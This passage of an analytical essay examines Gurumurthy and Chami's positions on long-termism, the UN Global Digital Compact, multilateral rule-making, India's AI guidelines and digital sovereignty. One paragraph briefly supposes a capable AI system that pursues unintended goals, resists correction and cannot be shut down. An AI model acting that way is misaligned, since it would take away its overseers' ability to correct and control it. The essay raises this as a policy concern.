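The weakest passage in the 2026 interview is about "long-termism". Gurumurthy and Chami urged civil society groups to reject it, along with the dogmatic faith that technology drives social progress. They described long-termism as a belief in "the inevitability of AI's existential risks to humanity becoming a reality". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

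Philosophers use "longtermism" differently, to mean the moral view that improving the far future is a key priority of our time. This view involves no prediction about AI, and someone who cares only about people alive today can still worry that AI might kill them. Policy writers often connect longtermism with worries about AI. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, for example, credits "long-termist scholars" with drawing attention to existential risks.

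Gurumurthy has some sympathy with the moral view herself. In 2020 she borrowed the biologist Rachel Carson's idea that society should judge a technology by "consequences remote in time and place". In the 2026 interview she and Chami included the rights of future generations among the principles that should guide AI policy.

Most researchers who worry about AI also do not claim that catastrophe is inevitable. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at about one in ten over the next century. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky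 and Nate Soares, comes closest to the view that Gurumurthy and Chami reject. But even their claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop companies from doing so.

A better version of the objection would be that talk of future catastrophe can draw money and political effort away from people whom AI already harms, and can support the idea that only a few leading companies are competent to handle the technology. Gurumurthy and Chami come close to this when they attack the "myth of ungovernability". Many researchers who worry about extinction would agree with them on this, since they also want governments to regulate AI companies. The two sides would still disagree about priorities, which depend partly on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come.

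Rapid progress makes it harder to treat the risk as remote. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate, mostly in software, had doubled in length about every seven months since 2019. The trend may have sped up in 2024. If progress continues at such a rate, governments have less time to make rules than the abilities of today's models would suggest, though the trend does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

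### If AI becomes far more capable

Gurumurthy's 2020 argument about concentrated ownership assumed that the companies with the most data would keep their lead. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic became leading AI companies without first owning a large consumer platform, by training on text that others could also collect and by using enormous computing power. IT for Change has adjusted to this with a policy brief on chips and cloud computing, which it submitted to the G20's research network in June 2024. If AI now speeds up AI research, the argument would become stronger for a different reason, because the companies with the best models can use them to build better ones. Giving rivals a copy of the data would then do less to help them catch up.

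Gurumurthy's complaint about private control would also become stronger. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Those may be good reasons for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whose work went into the model, which matters more as models become more powerful.

Her warning about data labelling also holds up. Labelling was a poor route to development in 2020, and it will be a worse one if models learn to label data themselves, because losing the work would matter more than bad pay. She and Chami were probably too relaxed in 2023 when they said that generative AI would not immediately affect workers in the Global South. By 2026 they were warning that AI assistants threatened the gains India had made in software and outsourcing.

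The claim that society deserves a share of AI because it supplied the data is harder to judge. Models can learn from material that other models generate, and in fields such as mathematics a computer can check their answers. As that becomes more common, each new human contribution may add less. This would weaken the claim if the public's share depends on what people contribute now, but not if it rests on the accumulated knowledge that made the first models possible. Gurumurthy and Chami use both ideas without choosing between them.

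Limits on AI agents would become more urgent, but they would have to cover more than Gurumurthy and Chami discuss. Gurumurthy and Chami worry about malicious people who misuse agents. Researchers on existential risk also worry about a highly capable system that pursues goals nobody intended and resists correction. In 2018 Gurumurthy and Bharthur wrote of taming "runaway machine intelligence", but their remedy was a code about the purposes for which people use AI. Checks after release, which Gurumurthy and Chami recommended in 2026, work for harms that a regulator can reverse, such as unfair loan refusals. They would come too late for a system that its operators could no longer shut down, and public ownership would not make that system safer.

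## Who should make the rules: India and the United Nations

Gurumurthy thinks governments should write binding rules for data and AI. At the United Nations, she defends *multilateral* rule-making, in which states negotiate with each other, against *multistakeholder* forums, in which governments, companies and civil groups take part as rough equals. In India, she asks for a general law where the government prefers guidelines. She has made most of these arguments with Chami.

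### Why governments

The dispute goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to all but can't make decisions. Governments also promised "enhanced cooperation", a process for settling public policy on the internet among themselves as equals. Two UN working groups tried to agree on what this meant and failed. In a South Centre article of April 2024, Gurumurthy, Chami and two colleagues blamed the United States and its technology companies for the stalemate.

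They argue that multistakeholder forums don't produce decisions in the public interest just by bringing all interests together. Someone has to decide who may take part and whose claim prevails. Bot Populi's *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise*, a 2023 brief by five IT for Change staff including Gurumurthy and Chami, contrasts these forums with the International Labour Organization. Workers and employers take part there too, but its rules settle how member states nominate them, whereas nobody has settled who speaks for internet users.

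The argument is strongest for questions about who pays. For example, if large platforms are members of a forum that decides by consensus, they can block a proposal to tax them to fund rural internet connections. The argument is weaker for technical standards, because companies that run networks know things that ministries don't, and a bad standard soon causes visible faults.

Gurumurthy and Chami's example of COVAX, the partnership that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries, is less convincing. They blame the partnership model for protecting drug companies' patents. But states also contributed to COVAX's shortage of vaccines, because rich governments bought up doses first and India restricted exports in 2021.

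### What the articles on the Compact asked for

In 2023, while the Global Digital Compact was still at the consultation stage, Gurumurthy and Chami, in *Global Digital Compact*, subtitled "linchpin for a future multilateralism?", made four demands:

- public money for digital infrastructure in the Global South, partly from a "Digital Development Tax" on platform companies that the UN Secretary-General had proposed;
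- international control of the internet's core resources, including ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names and is incorporated in the United States;
- binding rules on data that respect each state's right to govern it and give communities a share of the benefits;
- binding human rights duties for states and companies, with penalties for companies.

They also wanted a treaty on digital human rights and a new UN agency for frontier technologies. Their target was for the poorer half of the population, both within countries and worldwide, to receive half the value of the digital economy by 2030. The poorer half of humanity receives less than a tenth of world income, so meeting that target would take far more than aid for data centres.

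Their model for sharing the benefits of data was the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries control access to their plants, animals and microbes and can claim part of what others earn from them. Governments signed the parent convention in 1992, and the protocol took effect in 2014. The United States has joined neither. In August 2024, Gurumurthy and Chami themselves described how companies get around the protocol by downloading genetic sequences from open databases that allow anonymous access. This supports their view that open data needs rules, but it also shows how a binding agreement can fail.

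A draft was available by April 2024. The South Centre article welcomed its proposals for a UN advisory service on digital human rights and a scientific panel on AI, partly because its authors thought a binding agreement was unlikely soon. They objected that the draft urged states to legislate on surveillance but asked them to do much less to curb companies' market power. They also wanted core digital infrastructure to be publicly owned, while the draft described it only as "shared digital systems".

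Gurumurthy and Chami were harsher in August, when they argued in Bot Populi that the fourth revision relied on private investment and treated "interoperability" as a remedy for unequal data economies. Interoperability originally meant that computer systems can exchange data. Two countries' hospitals could record blood tests in the same format but follow different rules on whether an insurer may buy the results. Gurumurthy and Chami feared that the Compact would push poorer countries to align the rules as well as the formats.

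Gurumurthy and Chami's evidence on investment is mixed. Only 5 per cent of the world's population lived beyond the reach of mobile broadband, while another 38 per cent lived within reach but did not use it. These figures undermine the idea that private networks alone will connect everyone, but they are a better argument for making phones and data cheaper than for building more public infrastructure. Their AI example supports their case better. After Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, investors pulled out of local companies, although Ghana NLP and Lesan did better than Meta in some African languages. Gurumurthy and Chami proposed a publicly funded international laboratory for AI, modelled on the physics centre CERN.

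### What governments adopted

The adopted Compact gave them some institutions but very little binding law. The right-hand column of the table draws mainly on a 2025 brief by Aishwarya Narayanan for the South Centre.

| Issue | What Gurumurthy and Chami wanted | What the Compact contains |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | a treaty process | a non-binding text, with a review in 2027-28 |
| Money | a platform tax and earmarked aid | private investment, development banks, voluntary funds for AI skills and a call for more digital aid |
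| Data | freedom for states to set their own terms; benefit-sharing | interoperable rules and cross-border flows; a working group that also considers benefit-sharing |
| Companies | enforceable duties | calls for transparency and respect for human rights |
| New bodies | a specialised UN agency | a scientific panel on AI, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a coordination office |

In October, Bot Populi published their advice to civil society groups. They wanted campaigners to keep Big Tech from capturing the data working group and to press rich countries on aid, which stood at 0.37 per cent of national income in 2023 against a UN target of 0.7. They also proposed a campaign for a UN Human Rights Council resolution on digital rights. Much of this practical advice concerns the details of existing bodies or ones the Compact had just created.

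Gurumurthy and Chami, in *The Global Digital Compact*, describe the adopted text as "add and stir", a phrase for policies that mention women and leave everything else unchanged. The text includes support for women's connectivity, science education and entrepreneurship, and a promise to counter sexual and gender-based violence, but no liability for companies that profit from misogynistic content. It leaves women working in AI supply chains to rely on corporate responsibility. These criticisms are fair, but the claim that the Compact relies "only on failed market mechanisms" for infrastructure goes too far, since it also includes a request for governments to put more of their aid into digital projects, though without naming a sum.

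This outcome is a problem for the argument that rules should be multilateral, because governments negotiated the text. According to Narayanan, developing countries wanted the UN at the centre of digital governance, while developed countries preferred a multistakeholder approach and resisted new institutions. If states must reach consensus, the United States can block rules just as the platforms can in a multistakeholder forum. Majority voting would avoid this, but the countries where the largest companies are based could ignore the result.

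### The technologists' objection

On 1 July 2024, 39 technologists criticised the drafts from the other side in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). They included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. They argued that the internet works because it has no centre of control. Volunteers in open standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, agree on how networks connect, and each network joins for its own reasons. The signatories feared that some proposals would put a hierarchy above this work. They also complained that governments were negotiating the Compact with little opportunity for anyone else to take part.

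The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition that includes IT for Change, replied in August. According to Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today* (2024), the Forum saw the warning as alarmist and argued that the existing arrangements had let Big Tech build "fiefdoms" on a once open internet. It supported the Compact as a needed agreement between governments. Chami added that multistakeholder forums had let the largest companies take control of the rules.

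The two sides were partly talking about different things. In their letter, the engineers defend the way they maintain protocols and accept that governments must deal with many abuses. The Forum objects to companies that used those protocols to build monopolies, which no standards body could have prevented. A good compromise would leave technical standards to the engineers and competition, tax and labour rules to governments. But the engineers had some reason to worry, because Gurumurthy and Chami also suggested in 2023 that a UN body might oversee the internet's technical governance.

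On 19 August, Cerf co-signed a letter endorsing the third revision of the Compact and its main proposals on internet governance. Bot Populi calls this backtracking, but he may also have been responding to a changed text, and he was writing as chair of a leadership panel of the Internet Governance Forum. In heise online's *Renowned internet developers warn against centralization of network governance*, Cerf called stronger state supervision almost inevitable and said the signatories wanted to protect global connectivity and the free flow of information.

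Later decisions suited the engineers better. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and extended the summit process to 2035, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026). Gurumurthy and Chami had asked for a stronger Forum, but they wanted it to complement decisions by governments.

### India's light-touch rules

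In Kalia's February 2026 interview, Gurumurthy and Chami described India's approach as "market-first". The state helps domestic companies pay for computing power, opens public datasets to them and gives them tax incentives, but places few binding duties on them in return. They doubted that this approach had produced much. The government had recognised 161,150 start-ups by January 2025, but only some of them build core AI products.

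Gurumurthy and Chami want a general law that extends the constitution's fundamental rights to AI, along with laws for particular sectors and new bodies to enforce them. The Indian constitution bans discrimination and also allows affirmative action for disadvantaged groups. If a private employer uses AI to choose whom to interview, a ban on discrimination might only require the model to treat equally qualified applicants alike, while a duty to help disadvantaged groups could also require the employer to look for Dalit applicants whom its usual recruitment never reaches. Gurumurthy and Chami do not say how far such duties should go, which a court would need to know.

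The government took the opposite course in its AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Analytics Insight's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation* reports that he also expected a law to become necessary later, depending on "emerging risks and capabilities", and promised swift action if the need became urgent. ANI reported that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told critics that the guidelines are proportionate to risk and do not permit unrestricted use of high-risk systems.

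The case for waiting is reasonable. A law written in 2023 might have covered chatbots and missed AI agents, and a small company in Bengaluru can afford fewer compliance lawyers than Google. The promise of swift action is harder to believe. India passed its data protection law six years after the Supreme Court's privacy judgment and issued the rules needed to apply it only in November 2025. Since AI is changing much faster than that, a better version of light-touch regulation would give a regulator emergency powers now and leave the detailed rules until later.

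Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, offers a third position in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?* (2024). She argues that Indian policy starts from the technology and then looks for problems to apply it to. Farmers' troubles, for example, come largely from landownership and unequal trade rules. Vipra wants clear liability when AI causes harm and more research into alternatives to today's large models. She would also use public digital systems to break up monopolies, as India's payments network partly does. Her advice to wait for strong evidence that generative AI is useful before spending heavily on it is out of date, because models have improved so much since 2024. Her liability proposals remain current and are easier to turn into law than a general appeal to constitutional values.

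### From Bletchley to Delhi

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the fourth in a series of international AI summits and the first in the Global South. In the interview, Gurumurthy and Chami criticised the prominence of experts and industry and said the organisers could have included a wider range of voices. Still, Gurumurthy and Chami thought the summit opened some space for a vision led by the South. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) also found that civil society had little meaningful part in the summits.

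Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), the March article also known as "A Brief History of Global AI Governance", is more critical and presents the summit series as a retreat from safety. According to the article, participants at Bletchley in 2023 agreed that governments should presume a model dangerous until proven safe. In Seoul in 2024, attention narrowed to severe risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris statement of 2025 only "noted" those commitments, and the United States did not sign it. More than 90 countries endorsed the Delhi declaration, which relies on "industry-led voluntary measures".

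The authors are right about the general direction, but they make the decline look steeper than it was. The Bletchley declaration does not require companies to prove a model safe first. The authors also call the companies' Seoul commitments "empty promises that did not see the light of day", but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks by early 2025. It would be fairer to object that the companies choose their own limits and can change them.

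The second half of the article is about power between states. About two-thirds of data centres are in the United States, China or Europe, and Africa has less than 1 per cent of world capacity. The authors conclude that most countries cannot catch up and should stop trying to compete on the same terms. They also describe how the US used tariffs against countries that regulated its technology companies. Their main example is Brazil, which the US targeted soon after BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, China and India, endorsed digital sovereignty. The timing suggests a link, but President Trump also gave the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, as a reason.

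India faced similar pressure, and the authors think it should have used the summit to build a coalition for digital sovereignty. They wanted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for July 2026, to take up proposals for a precautionary approach with public and corporate accountability, and for practical support for countries in the Global South. Richer and more powerful actors would carry more of the burden, on the model of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in climate agreements. The demand for precaution would also appeal to many researchers worried about existential risk, whose concerns Gurumurthy and Chami had dismissed as long-termism a month earlier.

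A binding agreement was still a long way off in 2026. According to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the US accepted only voluntary coordination. Komaitis (2026), in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?*, thought the Dialogue would decide whether Delhi's principles became enforceable standards. But in August, Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, still described rival American, Chinese and UN models, with poorer states under pressure to choose between them. Willing countries could start without Washington by setting common safety and labour rules for selling AI in their markets. The tariff threats show what this might cost them, so a group of large markets would have a better chance than a single country.

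### Whose sovereignty?

Gurumurthy now relies heavily on governments, but she and Chami still recognize the dangers of state power that she warned about when discussing Aadhaar and state profiling. In their 2023 article, they ask for a treaty that protects people from "state excess" as well as corporate impunity, and the October 2024 article defends a right to encryption. In the interview with Kalia, they listed secret state surveillance among the ways people turn AI into a weapon.

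The difficulty is in their other demand, that the UN recognise each state's autonomy over data. A government could require messaging companies to store data locally, then order them to hand over journalists' contacts, and defend both steps as digital sovereignty. A human rights treaty would help the journalists only if it limited that sovereignty and could be enforced. The March article gives the example of China, which declined to accept a non-binding international text on AI and nuclear weapons, partly on the ground that such rules could violate its sovereignty.

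Vipra's definition avoids much of this. She argues that sovereignty should not mean the government's freedom "to impose its wishes on its own people", and judges it by whether technology serves public welfare. A state's right to control data would then depend on how it uses the data. Gurumurthy and Chami probably agree, since they complain that India's trade deal with Britain follows an agenda close to Big Tech's. But India made that deal as a sovereign state, and autonomy, as they define it in the Compact articles, would protect its right to do so.

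The same problem would arise with their proposed Indian law. The data protection act of 2023 lets the central government exempt its own agencies. An AI law could copy that clause, and would then protect people from a bank's software but not from a welfare ministry's. Gurumurthy and Chami call for new bodies to enforce rights, but in the interview they do not say whether those bodies should be independent of the government or able to stop a ministry from using a system.
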